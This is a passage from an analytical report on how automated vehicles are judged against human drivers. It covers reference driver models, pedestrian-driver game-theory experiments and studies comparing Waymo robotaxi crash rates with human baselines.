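The threshold model braked in 34 events, and in 27 of those it braked later than the human. It did not brake in the other four events, none of which ended in a crash. In three of these, the time to collision was still above 2 s when the reaction time ended, and it then grew because the other car was accelerating. In the fourth, the simulated car was already passing the other car.

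All three crashes involved a car moving sideways relatively fast, as in the abrupt cut-in above. Olleja and colleagues blame the model's fixed reaction time and its reliance on the other car's position in the lane without accounting for that car's sideways speed. They conclude that the model does not represent a competent and careful driver.

A later thesis, *Driving Behavior and Safety Targets* (Olleja, 2026), proposes a definition of a lane change that includes sideways speed. This should help, but it would not be enough in the abrupt example. Even if the modelled driver noticed the swerve the instant it began, the reaction time of 1.15 s would leave a gap of 8.5 m, and the driver needs about 9.5 m. The reaction time must also be shorter in urgent situations, as Olleja and colleagues recommend.

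The half-second delay may be slightly overstated. Olleja and colleagues count the human response from the moment the car decelerates at 0.2 m/s², which a driver can produce by easing off the accelerator. The threshold model has no easing-off stage, so part of the difference could be the time a person takes to go from easing off to braking, though this would not explain the three crashes.

The fuzzy safety model prevented every crash, but in five events it braked more than 2 s before the human driver. In one of them, it braked for a vehicle still two lanes away. Olleja and colleagues suspect the model reacts to small sideways movements well before a lane change begins, and they say it may be too careful.

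### How the selection of events affects the result

Olleja and colleagues included only near-crashes, so every human driver in the sample had avoided a crash. Their crash-free record therefore comes from how the events were selected and can't be counted as a finding. Another driver of equal ability might have crashed in some of the same events, because each person's reaction time varies.

This probably accounts for little of the difference. The search that produced the sample found 685 cut-in events, three of which were crashes. At that rate, 38 events would include about 0.2 crashes, compared with three for the threshold model. The expected number should be somewhat higher because the 38 events were more severe than the rest, but it would have to be many times higher to reach three.

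The sample also leaves out some of the best drivers, because SHRP2 researchers found near-crashes mainly by searching for hard braking and swerving. Someone who saw the cut-in coming and slowed down early would rarely appear. Drivers under 35 made up 66% of the sample, compared with 32% of licensed US drivers. But the selection also excluded events in which distraction had contributed, which removes some of the worst drivers. Olleja and colleagues believe the sample is closer to average drivers, or slightly worse ones, than to competent and careful drivers.

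If they are right, a competent and careful driver should have braked earlier than most of these people. That makes the threshold model look worse. It also makes the fuzzy model's early braking harder to criticize, because the sample excludes the drivers who might have braked equally early.

Ordinary traffic provides better evidence against the fuzzy model. Mattas and colleagues applied both models to highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. Olleja and colleagues report that the fuzzy model often braked for cars in the next lane that never crossed the lane marking. A driver who did this regularly would annoy passengers and surprise the drivers behind.

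An overcautious model can also make the legal standard too strict. Suppose a car drifts slightly towards the lane marking, then swerves across it two seconds later. The fuzzy model may already have slowed for the drift and so avoid the crash. If a competent human would have ignored the drift and been unable to avoid the crash, the model wrongly classes it as preventable. The threshold model can make the standard too lenient, so that an AV is excused for crashes that ordinary drivers avoid.

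Thirty-eight events are too few to show how either model performs in general, and the sample excludes every cut-in where the driver avoided a crash by steering. But a model meant to represent a competent and careful driver should not crash in three events where real drivers, who were probably closer to average, did not.

### Which crashes count as preventable

De Gelder and Op den Camp write that the estimated chance of preventing a collision depends strongly on the driver model. They ran only one model, so they did not test this claim, but it is easy to confirm with arithmetic.

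Their modelled driver has an average reaction time of 0.92 s and brakes at up to 6 m/s². Suppose this driver and the threshold model's driver notice the same cut-in at the same moment, with a closing speed of 10 m/s. If the first driver reacts in the average time and then immediately brakes at 6 m/s², it needs a gap of 17.5 m to avoid a crash. The threshold model's driver needs 21 m because, although it brakes harder, it starts later and its braking builds up more slowly. An AV's crash at a gap of 19 m would therefore be excusable under the threshold model but not under the other.

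The result also depends on how "preventable" is defined. De Gelder and Op den Camp vary the reaction time between runs and count a collision as preventable if the driver avoids it in more than half of them. At 19 m, their driver would avoid the collision in about three quarters of the runs, so the collision counts as preventable. An authority that used the same model but required success in 90% of runs would classify it as unpreventable.

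Their results also suggest a simple way to check any reference driver, by calculating how often it would crash in daily use. They took the frequency of cut-ins and of braking by the car ahead from 63 hours of recorded driving on urban roads, rural roads and highways. The modelled driver crashed in about 1 in 490 cut-ins and 1 in 1,280 braking events. At the recorded frequencies, it would crash about every 39 hours. By comparison, Michigan's rate of 3 crashes per million miles is equivalent to one every 11,000 hours at an average of 30 mph.

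Unreported crashes can't explain a difference that large. Either the modelled driver is much worse than a real one, perhaps because real drivers anticipate cut-ins, or the simulation produces dangerous events far more often than they occur on real roads. De Gelder and Op den Camp present the model as a proof of concept and say its realism needs further evidence. An authority that used the model without that evidence would excuse an AV for many crashes that ordinary drivers prevent.

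### Waymo's attentive driver

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, has developed its own reference driver, called NIEON. The name stands for a non-impaired road user with "eyes on the conflict", meaning someone who is sober and watching the road. Olleja and colleagues describe it as a model based on surprise. The driver expects other road users to behave in a certain way and starts to respond when their actions no longer fit that expectation. A sudden swerve contradicts the expectation sooner than a slow drift does, so NIEON avoids the main fault of the threshold model.

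A company can compare its car's response in a collision with that of a reference driver model, as Waymo did after one of its cars struck a child in Santa Monica in January 2026. The result depends heavily on the model's assumptions. In an example with invented figures, a child runs out from behind a parked van, 8 m in front of a car travelling at 8 m/s (29 km/h), and the driver can brake at 7 m/s².

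| Speed on approach | Response time | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s | 0.4 s | Stops in time |
| 8 m/s | 0.6 s | 4.4 m/s |
| 8 m/s | 0.8 s | 6.4 m/s |
| 8 m/s | 1.0 s | 8.0 m/s |
| 6 m/s | 0.8 s | Stops in time |

The response times of a driver who stops in time and one who hits the child at full speed differ by 0.6 s. An AV that hit the child at 3 m/s would look better than a human driver with a response time of 0.6 s and worse than one with a response time of 0.4 s.

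In the last row, a driver who had slowed to 6 m/s because children might be hidden behind the parked vehicles would have stopped, even with a response time of 0.8 s. Olleja's thesis distinguishes crash avoidance, the immediate response to an imminent crash, from conflict avoidance, acting early enough to keep an emergency from developing. A model of response timing describes only crash avoidance. If the modelled driver starts at the AV's speed, the comparison can show that the AV reacted faster than an attentive person, but not that a careful person would have been going that fast.

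### A driver model built on expectations

Researchers at Delft University of Technology and Waymo have since built a fuller model, which also simulates how drivers choose between braking and steering. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025) describes the model, which is based on a theory from neuroscience that people act to keep what they observe close to what they expect and prefer. For a driver, that means making progress, staying in lane and not crashing.

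The modelled driver judges distance and speed from how large another vehicle looks and how fast it appears to grow, so small changes far away are hard to notice. The driver then imagines several ways the other vehicle might move, giving more weight to those that follow the rules of the road. If the current plan starts to look bad in these imagined futures, surprise accumulates. When the surprise reaches a threshold, the driver compares a limited number of new plans and picks the best one.

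In one simulation, the driver follows another car at 15 m/s with a time gap of 1.5 s, and the car ahead brakes hard. The driver takes 0.6 s to perceive the braking, another 0.6 s to accumulate enough surprise, and 0.2 s to move a foot to the brake, for a total of 1.4 s. At 25 m/s with a gap of 1 s, the driver changes plan after only 0.6 s. In Regulation 157's threshold model, this delay would be the same in both cases.

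The model also reproduces human failures. In a driving simulator at the University of Leeds, an oncoming car swerved towards participants at one of three angles. Most people avoided it at the steep and shallow angles, but at the medium angle most crashed. The model crashed in 82% of its medium-angle runs. Schumann and colleagues attribute this to uncertainty about where the oncoming car would go and the driver's expectation that it would return to its own lane.

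They adjusted the model's settings by hand to fit this experiment and earlier braking data, then kept those settings for a third test, in which a car at an intersection turned right on red into the driver's lane. They report that the model closely matches human behaviour in the simulator studies. The third test is the most convincing evidence because they had not fitted the model to it, but it covers only two variants, with 26 human responses to each.

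A driver model can be realistic without being a suitable legal standard. When Schumann and colleagues let the modeled driver consider ten times as many plans, the crash rate at the medium angle fell from 82% to 52%. The lower planning capacity is closer to what people do, but the higher one might be closer to what we would want from a competent driver. The simulator data can't determine which of them an AV should have to match. Four of the seven investigators work at Waymo, which has a stake in the answer because authorities and the public will judge its cars, among others, by such models.

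All three tests involve conflicts between vehicles, so they provide no direct evidence about pedestrians. An unsignalized crossing would be difficult for this kind of model because the driver's expectations are less clear. Schumann and colleagues programmed the relevant rule for each situation, such as staying in lane or giving way. At a crossing, some drivers expect a pedestrian at the kerb to wait and others expect her to step out. Drivers who expect her to wait would be surprised when she moved and would respond later. Anyone building a reference driver for crossings has to decide which expectation a careful driver should have.

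### The rules adopted in 2026

In June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations approved rules for automated driving that cover more than lane keeping. Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* explains that the rules consist of two parallel texts, UN Regulation 185 under a 1958 international agreement and Global Technical Regulation 26 under a 1998 one.

Regulation 185 is not yet in force, and the United Nations (2026) still calls it a draft in a treaty notice of 30 July. It becomes law for the parties to the 1958 agreement unless more than a fifth of them object by the end of January 2027, six months after the notice. It would then take effect on the day of its adoption, except in countries that had objected or had chosen not to apply it yet. UN News predicted in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* that it would take effect about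 a month after the June vote, which was too early for this regulation.

The committee for the 1998 agreement has established Global Technical Regulation 26, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. Countries implement it through their own laws. Bennett Jones, a Canadian law firm, expects Canada to update its vehicle safety standards in the coming years.

The new rules require an automated driving system to be safe "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver", according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. UN News shortens this to a "competent human driver", omitting "careful". Care may matter more than competence at a crossing, since slowing down before a pedestrian steps out is a matter of care.

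The same document summarizes a proposed explanation of the phrase, in which the competent and careful driver is a general concept that does not depend on any particular technology. Under this proposal, manufacturers should explain how they define this driver and apply the definition. They may use a reference driver model, an approach based on the vehicle's behaviour, or a combination, and no approach is presumed better than the others. If they use data on human drivers, they should select, process and interpret the data appropriately. They should also account for "national specificities".

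This explanation is not binding. It is part of draft guidance that the UN forum may adopt in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

Not prescribing a single model seems sensible, because both models in Regulation 157 have serious faults. But this also lets a manufacturer choose a lenient model. In the 19 m cut-in, a crash counts as unavoidable under one model but avoidable under another. An authority can guard against this by asking for results from more than one model, and for evidence that each model avoids the crashes that real drivers avoid.

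National differences matter especially at unsignalized crossings. An AV that drove past a person waiting at the kerb would ignore the British rule for zebra crossings but might comply with the Minnesota statute, which protects only people already crossing. A manufacturer could account for this by giving the reference driver each place's rules. Local habits are harder to account for. A model fitted to recordings from the two Minnesota intersections where no driver yielded would never stop for a pedestrian, and treating that behaviour as a national specificity would make a common failure to yield the standard for careful driving.

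## Whether people treat automated vehicles as they treat human drivers

Models built from traffic recordings describe how people behave around human drivers, so a researcher who uses one to judge an AV assumes that pedestrians and other drivers will treat the AV the same way. In the 2017 bus study, Chen and colleagues built in this assumption by having each simulated pedestrian pick a walking speed and keep to it, whichever driver was approaching.

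People could treat an AV differently because it moves differently or because they can see that nobody is driving it. If it drove exactly as a human would, a pedestrian might still react to the empty driver's seat.

Researchers disagree about whether pedestrians will be bolder or more cautious around automated vehicles (AVs). Hulse (2022), in *Pedestrians' perceived vulnerability and observed behaviours relating to crossing and passing interactions*, reports a prediction that pedestrians will feel less vulnerable around AVs and take more risks. Pu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Vehicle-Type-Specific Pedestrian Crash Avoidance Behavior in Safety-Critical Interactions*, note that an AV cannot make eye contact or wave someone across, and suspect that uncertainty about what it will do makes people more cautious. Kalantari, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Who goes first?*, cite observations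 at six sites in three European countries, where drivers and pedestrians rarely used such signals, so their absence may matter less than it seems.

### Go or yield

Game theory is a way to work out how each party should respond to the other. Suppose a driver and a pedestrian reach a crossing together, and each must either go or yield. The table gives the seconds each would lose, with the driver's loss first. The numbers are invented, and a crash counts as a loss of 100 s.

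| | Pedestrian goes | Pedestrian yields |
|---|---|---|
| Driver goes | 100, 100 | 0, 3 |
| Driver yields | 3, 0 | 5, 5 |

The two cells in which one party goes and the other yields are Nash equilibria, because neither party would gain by switching alone. The theory doesn't determine which of these will happen, so researchers often use a mixed equilibrium, in which both parties choose at random. If the pedestrian goes with probability q, the driver's expected loss is 100q from going and 3q + 5(1 − q) from yielding. These are equal when q = 5/102, or 4.9%. The driver's probability of going is also 4.9%, so both would yield at the same time in about 90% of encounters.

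In the mixed equilibrium, penalizing the driver oddly changes only the pedestrian's behaviour, because each party's probability of going depends only on the other's losses. Suppose the crossing becomes a zebra, and a driver who goes now loses another 2 s as a penalty. The pedestrian then goes less often, with q falling to 3/102, or 2.9%.

The Leeds experiment confirmed that real pedestrians become bolder at a zebra crossing. For *Who goes first?*, Kalantari and colleagues linked a driving simulator to a room-sized pedestrian simulator so that a driver and a pedestrian could meet on the same virtual street. They recruited 32 pairs and gave each pair 40 encounters, half at a zebra crossing and half at an unmarked spot. The pedestrian waited behind a bus stop until a tone sounded, then stepped to the kerb with the car 3 to 7 s away. The researchers told both people to imagine that they were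 late for an important meeting but wanted to stay safe.

The pairs had no collisions in 1,279 recorded encounters. At the zebra crossing, every pedestrian went first when the car was at least 5 s away, but at the unmarked spot a little over 80% did so even when it was 7 s away. In the fitted model, each extra second multiplied the odds that the pedestrian would go first by 6.4, and the odds were 160 times lower without the zebra crossing.

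In *Driver-Pedestrian Interactions at Unsignalized Crossings*, Kalantari, Yang and colleagues (2023) then tested game-theoretic models on these encounters. Their baseline was a mixed equilibrium with losses taken from earlier research. In the model that performed best, each person repeatedly estimates what the other will do and updates the value of going and of yielding, until the probabilities stop changing. Its error was 70% lower than the baseline's at the zebra crossing and 67% lower at the unmarked spot. The researchers conclude that road users don't behave as the Nash equilibrium predicts, and suggest that people rely on rules of thumb and are often unaware that they are playing a game.

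The 70% figure overstates the case against the equilibrium, because the best model's losses also took account of who had priority, while the baseline's did not distinguish a zebra crossing from an unmarked one. But the equilibrium also did much worse when both methods used the revised losses, so the conclusion holds for the mixed version. The experiment provides less evidence about the two simple equilibria in the table, since one person went and the other waited in every recorded encounter. It also doesn't directly undermine the game model fitted to the INTERACTION recordings, which solves for a set of plans rather than probabilities.

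Both parties in these experiments were human. The results imply that AV software that expects pedestrians to follow a mixed equilibrium would often predict their behavior wrongly.

### Near-crashes on demand

Researchers also need simulators because ordinary recordings contain few near-crashes. Srinivasan, Schumann and colleagues (2023) describe this shortage in public datasets, including inD, rounD and INTERACTION, in *The COMMOTIONS Urban Interactions Driving Simulator Study Dataset*. They therefore staged two near-crashes for each of 80 participants during a drive of about 25 minutes. In one, a car pulled out of a side road when the participant was 3 or 4 seconds away. In the other, an oncoming car slowed and flashed its headlights, as British drivers do to give way, then accelerated as the participant turned across its path.

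This produced about 160 near-crashes. At the rate of close calls in the Minnesota video, researchers would have had to film about 33,000 encounters to collect as many, and those near-crashes would have been of many different kinds. The COMMOTIONS data include no pedestrians. The other car also followed a script, so the data can show how people respond to a sudden danger but not how two people settle who goes first.

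### Playing chicken with a real vehicle

If an AV always yields, the pedestrian's best choice in the table is always to go. Pedestrians learn to step out and the vehicle makes no progress, which engineers call the freezing robot problem. In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni and Fox (2026) tested a possible solution, in which the vehicle usually yields but has a small chance of not yielding.

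Their model, Sequential Chicken, divides both paths into squares and plays the go-or-yield game again at every step. Each party moves either one square (slow) or two (fast). When the vehicle is y squares from the collision point and the pedestrian is x squares away, the four cells of the table contain the values of the games that could follow:

| | Pedestrian slow | Pedestrian fast |
|---|---|---|
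| Vehicle slow | v(y − 1, x − 1) | v(y − 1, x − 2) |
| Vehicle fast | v(y − 2, x − 1) | v(y − 2, x − 2) |

Working backwards from the collision point gives the probability of yielding at each distance. This probability rises as the two road users get closer. Once one slows and the other doesn't, the order in which they cross is settled.

In the experiment, 27 pedestrians each crossed 20 times in front of a small self-driving vehicle with a safety operator on board. The vehicle's top speed was 0.2 m/s. To slow the pedestrians by a similar proportion, Soni and Fox had them put one foot on each floor tile. Of 5,773 data points, 572 involved a conflict, and the pedestrian eventually went first in 57% of those. That percentage is weak evidence of who usually goes first, because the operator moved the vehicle's starting point after each crossing to keep the contests close.

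The model fitted best when the pedestrian treated a crash as equivalent to a 3 s delay. Someone with that valuation would accept a 10% chance of a crash to save more than 0.3 s. The vehicle's program used 100 s, a figure based on earlier experiments, and Soni and Fox say they would expect a value of millions of seconds in real traffic.

Several features of the experiment help explain the low value. At 0.2 m/s, a collision would probably have done no harm. The model also counts a crash whenever both parties are within the last square or two of the collision point, so the 3 s may partly measure the discomfort of having a vehicle very close. Participants also knew that the operator could cut the power. The operator did so three times, and the pedestrians involved said they had been deliberately testing the operator and would otherwise have been less aggressive. Others may have relied on the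 operator without forcing a stop.

The 3 s is therefore the delay that participants treated as equivalent to a near miss with a very slow vehicle that had a person ready to stop it. A simulator that used this value for pedestrians on a city street would make them reckless. The experiment also had no human-driven vehicle for comparison, so it can't show whether the participants would have been more careful with a human driver.

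### Drivers facing three kinds of AV

*Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues, 2026) examines how drivers respond to an AV, using data from 50 drivers in a virtual-reality simulator. The drivers met an AV at an intersection with yield signs, in seven scenarios that differed in the turns and in who had the right of way. One AV always yielded, another never did, and a third imitated the decisions of human drivers in earlier recordings. Each AV matched the driver's approach speed so that both arrived at about the same time.

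The percentages below come from adding up the published trial counts.

| AV policy | Trials | Human driver went first |
|---|---|---|
| Never yields | 195 | 5% |
| Imitates human drivers | 200 | 58% |
| Always yields | 199 | 76% |

Even the AV that always yielded went first in 24% of trials, presumably because the human driver also yielded. This is the "both yield" cell of the table, and it delays everyone.

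Broaddus and colleagues then fitted a response map, a linear equation that predicts how hard the driver accelerates or brakes:

u = w₁ · (driver's recent positions) + w₂ · (AV's recent positions) + b

Here u is the driver's use of the pedals, w₁ and w₂ are sets of weights, and b is a constant. The positions cover 3 s and end half a second before the response, to allow for reaction time. Seven scenarios, three policies and two possible orders of crossing gave 42 groups of trials. They analysed 31 and excluded the others, mostly for lack of data.

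The maps differed between policies. In one scenario where the AV entered the intersection first, drivers braked for the AV that yielded and for the one that imitated people, but accelerated with the AV that never yielded, because it would soon be out of the way.

A model of how drivers respond to each other could therefore make wrong predictions around an AV that yields much more or much less than people do. But the AVs in the experiment moved differently from one another, and a driver would probably also respond differently to a pushy human than to a timid one. The experiment included no human-driven car, so the results don't show whether automation itself changes how drivers respond.

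### What lies behind 46% and 37%

Pu and colleagues report that pedestrians yielded in 46.07% of avoidance events with AVs and 37.15% of those with human-driven vehicles. They interpret the gap as greater caution towards AVs. The data come from the Argoverse 2 sensor logs, but neither percentage was calculated by counting recorded encounters.

The logs contained 411 close encounters between pedestrians and the car carrying the sensors, which Pu and colleagues treat as the AV, and 2,404 between pedestrians and other vehicles. They trained a separate model of pedestrian behaviour on 80% of each group. Each model then steered simulated pedestrians around recorded vehicles, and the percentages come from 29,934 of the resulting sequences for each vehicle type. The AV model learned from only about 330 real encounters, however many sequences it generates. Pedestrians could recognise the test car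 by its roof sensors, but it presumably had someone in the driver's seat.

The next table gives the share of events in which the pedestrian yielded. A vehicle counts as fast above 3.5 m/s and a pedestrian above 1.9 m/s.

| | AV | Human-driven |
|---|---|---|
| Fast vehicle, slow pedestrian | 73.6% | 77.5% |
| Slow vehicle, fast pedestrian | 2.6% | 2.9% |
| Both slow | 37.8% | Not given |
| All events | 46.07% | 37.15% |

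In both speed groups that allow a comparison, pedestrians yielded slightly less often to AVs. A different mix of speeds could reverse this in the total. If every event belonged to one of those two groups, matching the published totals would require a fast vehicle in 61% of AV events and 46% of human-driven ones. But Pu and colleagues describe nearly the opposite mix, in which human-driven vehicles tended to be faster and most AV events involved a slow vehicle and a fast pedestrian. With that mix, pedestrians should have yielded less often to AVs overall. Either the groups without published figures are very different, or the numbers contain a mistake.

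The vehicles in these sequences also replay their recorded paths, so they can't respond to the simulated pedestrians. A pedestrian counts as yielding only if the vehicle hardly brakes, so the percentages partly reflect how the recorded vehicles drove. The comparison matches speeds but not types of crossing, which could also affect the results.

In the recordings themselves, pedestrians moved at an average of 1.08 m/s near the test car and 1.28 m/s near other vehicles. Pu and colleagues associate slower crossing with caution, but people can also cross slowly because they feel confident. In the Leeds simulator, people took longer to cross at the zebra, where they had priority, than at the unmarked spot. The 46% and 37% figures are therefore poor evidence that pedestrians defer more to AVs.

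### Real danger or controlled conditions

In the Argoverse recordings, a mistake could have injured someone, but nobody controlled which pedestrian met which vehicle or at what speed. An experimenter can control these pairings and speeds, but only by removing most of the danger.

*Testing the Validity of Multiparticipant Distributed Simulation* (Kalantari, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares the Leeds simulator results with 562 recorded encounters at two marked crossings in the same city. In both settings, pedestrians went first more often when the car was further away in time. The correlation with the more similar crossing was 0.938, but it covers only five time gaps, and any two rising curves would correlate strongly. Times and walking speeds matched less well. Drivers who let the pedestrian go first lost an average of 4.49 s in the simulator and 2.56 s on the street, and pedestrians walked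 more slowly in the simulator. Kalantari and colleagues suspect that people felt less at risk in the laboratory and that the instruction to hurry led to longer stand-offs.

The evidence against the Nash equilibrium was also weaker in the street recordings than in the simulator. Most of the game models fitted the recordings about equally well, and at one crossing the baseline equilibrium model beat the more elaborate ones after a penalty for complexity. Kalantari and colleagues attribute the smaller differences between models to having fitted the recordings as a whole, whereas in the simulator they could fit each pair separately. This explanation is plausible, but a model for judging AVs usually has to describe a whole population too.

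Simulators therefore seem better at showing the direction of an effect than its size. The Lincoln pedestrians' tendency to yield more as the vehicle approached probably applies on real streets, but the 3 s value they assigned to a crash does not.

Chang, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *The Formation of Trust in Autonomous Vehicles after Interacting with Robotaxis*, studied 33 participants at uncontrolled intersections in an area where commercial robotaxis operate. The vehicles and traffic were real, but the participants knew that researchers were watching.

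To find out whether automation itself matters, researchers would have to change who seems to be driving without changing how the vehicle moves. An earlier linked-simulator experiment by Lyu and colleagues, which Kalantari and colleagues describe, came close to this. In trials without planned braking, pedestrians crossed less often in front of an AV than in front of a human driver. But the human drivers were told to yield if the pedestrian stepped out, while the AV drove on, so the pedestrians may have been responding to how the vehicle moved.

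Researchers could use the Leeds simulators to separate the two explanations. Pedestrians there saw a car with nobody at the wheel, although they knew a person was controlling it. If researchers told a random half of the pedestrians that software was driving, while a human still drove every car, any difference between the groups beyond chance would have to stem from what the pedestrians believed.

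## Comparisons between deployed robotaxis and human drivers

Crash records from public roads require no assumption about how people treat an AV, because the pedestrians and drivers in them encountered real ones. Waymo reports that its robotaxis, AVs that carry paying passengers, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is enough for a useful comparison with the crash rate of human drivers in the same cities. But a crash rate leaves out most of what happens at an unsignalized crossing, because a car that fails to yield there usually hits nobody.

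### Building a human baseline

A crash rate is the number of crashes divided by the number of miles driven. For human drivers, the crash counts usually come from police reports and the mileage from government estimates of traffic.

A robotaxi company's records show how often its own cars crash, so the analyst has to count crashed vehicles, not crashes, on the human side too. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide with each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. For the whole United States in 2022, Waymo gives 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, so using the lower figure would understate the human rate by more than 40%.

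The human driving used for comparison should also resemble the robotaxis' driving. Freeways and city streets have different crash rates, so Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025) calculated separate baselines for them in *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*. All five researchers work at Waymo. In its own comparison, Waymo compares its cars only with passenger vehicles on surface streets in the counties where it operates. It then gives more weight to the parts of each county where its cars drive most, because dense districts tend to have more crashes per mile. It can't adjust for time of day in the same way, because the government's mileage figures are annual averages.

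Waymo corrects its human baseline for unreported crashes, using a federal estimate that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police. If police records show 68 injury crashes, the corrected number is 68 / (1 − 0.32) = 100, so the correction raises the baseline by 47%. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles against a corrected baseline of 3.77, or 82% fewer. Without the correction, the baseline would be about 2.56 and the reduction 74%.

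### What counts as a crash

The reporting threshold can matter more than all of these. A federal rule called the Standing General Order requires AV companies to report their crashes to the US road safety regulator, and until June 2025 that included any physical contact. Human drivers seldom call the police about minor damage such as a scraped bumper.

In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by US insurers, published *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The study used robotaxi companies' descriptions of each incident to classify, as yes, maybe or no, whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 incidents over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. Human drivers in the same four urban areas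 had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles.

| Waymo incidents counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 372 | 7.45 | 83% more |
| "Yes" and "maybe" | 64 | 1.28 | 68% fewer |
| "Yes" only | 25 | 0.50 | 88% fewer |

Teoh and colleagues chose the middle row as their main result. It is the more conservative of the two rows that compare similar events, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 60% to 75% fewer crashes.

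Teoh and colleagues' judgements about what people would report to the police are subjective. As a check, they looked for signs of police involvement in the federal data and found them in 68% of the "yes" incidents, 42% of the "maybe" incidents and 16% of the "no" incidents. They conclude that the true number of police reports may be even lower than their estimate. The check is less reassuring than they suggest, because the "no" group is so large that its 16% comes to about 92 incidents. In total, about 180 incidents involved the police, more than the 159 that they classified as "yes" or "maybe".

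Police may well come out for a robotaxi when they would not for an ordinary car, so not all of these incidents belong in the comparison. But if 16% of the 308 Waymo incidents in the "no" group should have counted, that would add 49 crashes, and Waymo's rate would be 44% below the human rate instead of 68%. Waymo's rate is lower either way, but the size of the difference depends on judgements about the companies' own brief descriptions.

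### Injuries, empty cars and four cities

Waymo had 14 crashes with known injuries, which is 81% fewer per mile than human drivers had (interval 68% to 89%). Some of this difference arises because robotaxis often drive empty, as 31 of the 64 cars in the main comparison did.

Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, estimated how much empty vehicles lower the share of AV crashes in general that involve an injury. Among the more severe driverless crashes, 28% involved an injury, compared with 66% for human-driven vehicles. The share was 44% when the AV was occupied, so empty vehicles account for about 42% of the gap. This figure is rough because occupied and empty trips may differ in other ways, such as route and time of day.

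A similar adjustment to the IIHS data still leaves a large difference between Waymo and human drivers. In the occupied Waymo cars, 15 of 33 crashes involved an injury or an unknown outcome, compared with 6 of 31 in the empty ones. If the proportion had been as high in the empty cars as in the occupied ones, there would have been about 29 such crashes in total instead of 21. Even if all 29 had caused injuries, Waymo's rate would be 61% below the human rate.

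Waymo had 76% fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix, 71% fewer in Los Angeles, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 3% more in Austin, where it had only two crashes. Most of the gap between Phoenix and San Francisco comes from a difference in the human crash rate, which is 4.63 per million miles in Phoenix and 2.40 in San Francisco. The human rates for injury crashes are nearly the same, at 1.33 and 1.27. San Francisco's overall rate is probably lower because fewer minor crashes end up in police records there, partly because the threshold for reporting damage is $1,000 in California and $300 in Arizona. Waymo had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in Phoenix and 76% fewer in San Francisco, although those figures are based on only seven and five Waymo crashes.

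Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than they rear-ended human-driven cars, but the uncertainty interval for that estimate includes a difference of zero.

For pedestrians, the IIHS study has almost no statistical power. Waymo had one police-reportable crash with a pedestrian, while human drivers would have had about four over the same distance. The interval runs from 97% fewer crashes to 69% more. For cyclists, Waymo's estimated crash rate was 19% higher than the human rate, with an even wider interval, from 62% lower to 269% higher.

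### What the institute wants changed

IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that finding but also criticizes the federal data. Companies must report crashes but not miles, so outsiders can calculate a company's crash rate only if it volunteers its mileage. Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that does, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates*. For Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors owned, Teoh and colleagues could only describe the 41 driverless crashes that were possibly police-reportable.

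The records needed a lot of cleaning. Teoh and colleagues reduced 1,692 reports to 977 separate incidents, then removed about a quarter of these because the AV was on private property, a person was driving, or no real crash had occurred. Some companies had redacted the entire description. Teoh and colleagues call their method unsustainable as fleets grow. The institute wants standard codes for damage and crash type, as well as monthly mileage for each location, so that researchers can get results without reading every report.

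Software can read incident descriptions faster than people can, but it can't recover what a company left out. Jang used a language model to classify the descriptions by the same reasonable-person standard. Of the 512 incidents for which the company had named a police agency in the form, the model classified 240 as not reportable, nearly always because the description didn't mention the police.

To study companies that keep their mileage secret, Jang also compared the mix of crashes instead of the rate. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was less than half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. This comparison can't show whether any company's cars are safe, because a fleet could have a small share of turning crashes either because it turns well or because it has many crashes of other kinds.

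### Pedestrians in Waymo's own figures

Waymo's published pedestrian results cover many more miles than the IIHS study. Over 271.3 million miles, its cars had 7 crashes that injured a pedestrian, 93% fewer than the 93 Waymo estimates human drivers would have had. A standard calculation for small counts, which treats the estimate of 93 as exact, gives a 95% interval of 84% to 97% for the reduction. Waymo's *New Study* reported a similar reduction earlier, 92% over 56.7 million miles. Trips without anyone in the car can't explain much of the reduction, because the pedestrians at risk are outside the car.

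The figure of 93 is the weaker one. It implies 0.34 pedestrian injury crashes per million miles of human driving, about four times the rate of police-reported pedestrian crashes in the IIHS study. The correction for unreported crashes explains some of the difference. Most of the rest is presumably because the baselines cover different areas. Waymo weights its baseline towards the busy districts where its cars drive, while the IIHS baseline covers whole urban areas, which for San Francisco includes Oakland and other surrounding places.

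At the IIHS rate, human drivers would have had about 23 pedestrian crashes over Waymo's distance. Waymo's cars had seven, which is 69% fewer, with an interval of 37% to 88%. On either baseline, they injure fewer pedestrians per mile than human drivers do. Waymo's baseline is probably more accurate, because a taxi spends its time where people are walking. The company publishes the data that other researchers need to check the comparison, but it chose the method and benefits from the result. No independent group has yet produced a pedestrian comparison with enough crashes to establish the size of the reduction.

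### Human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco

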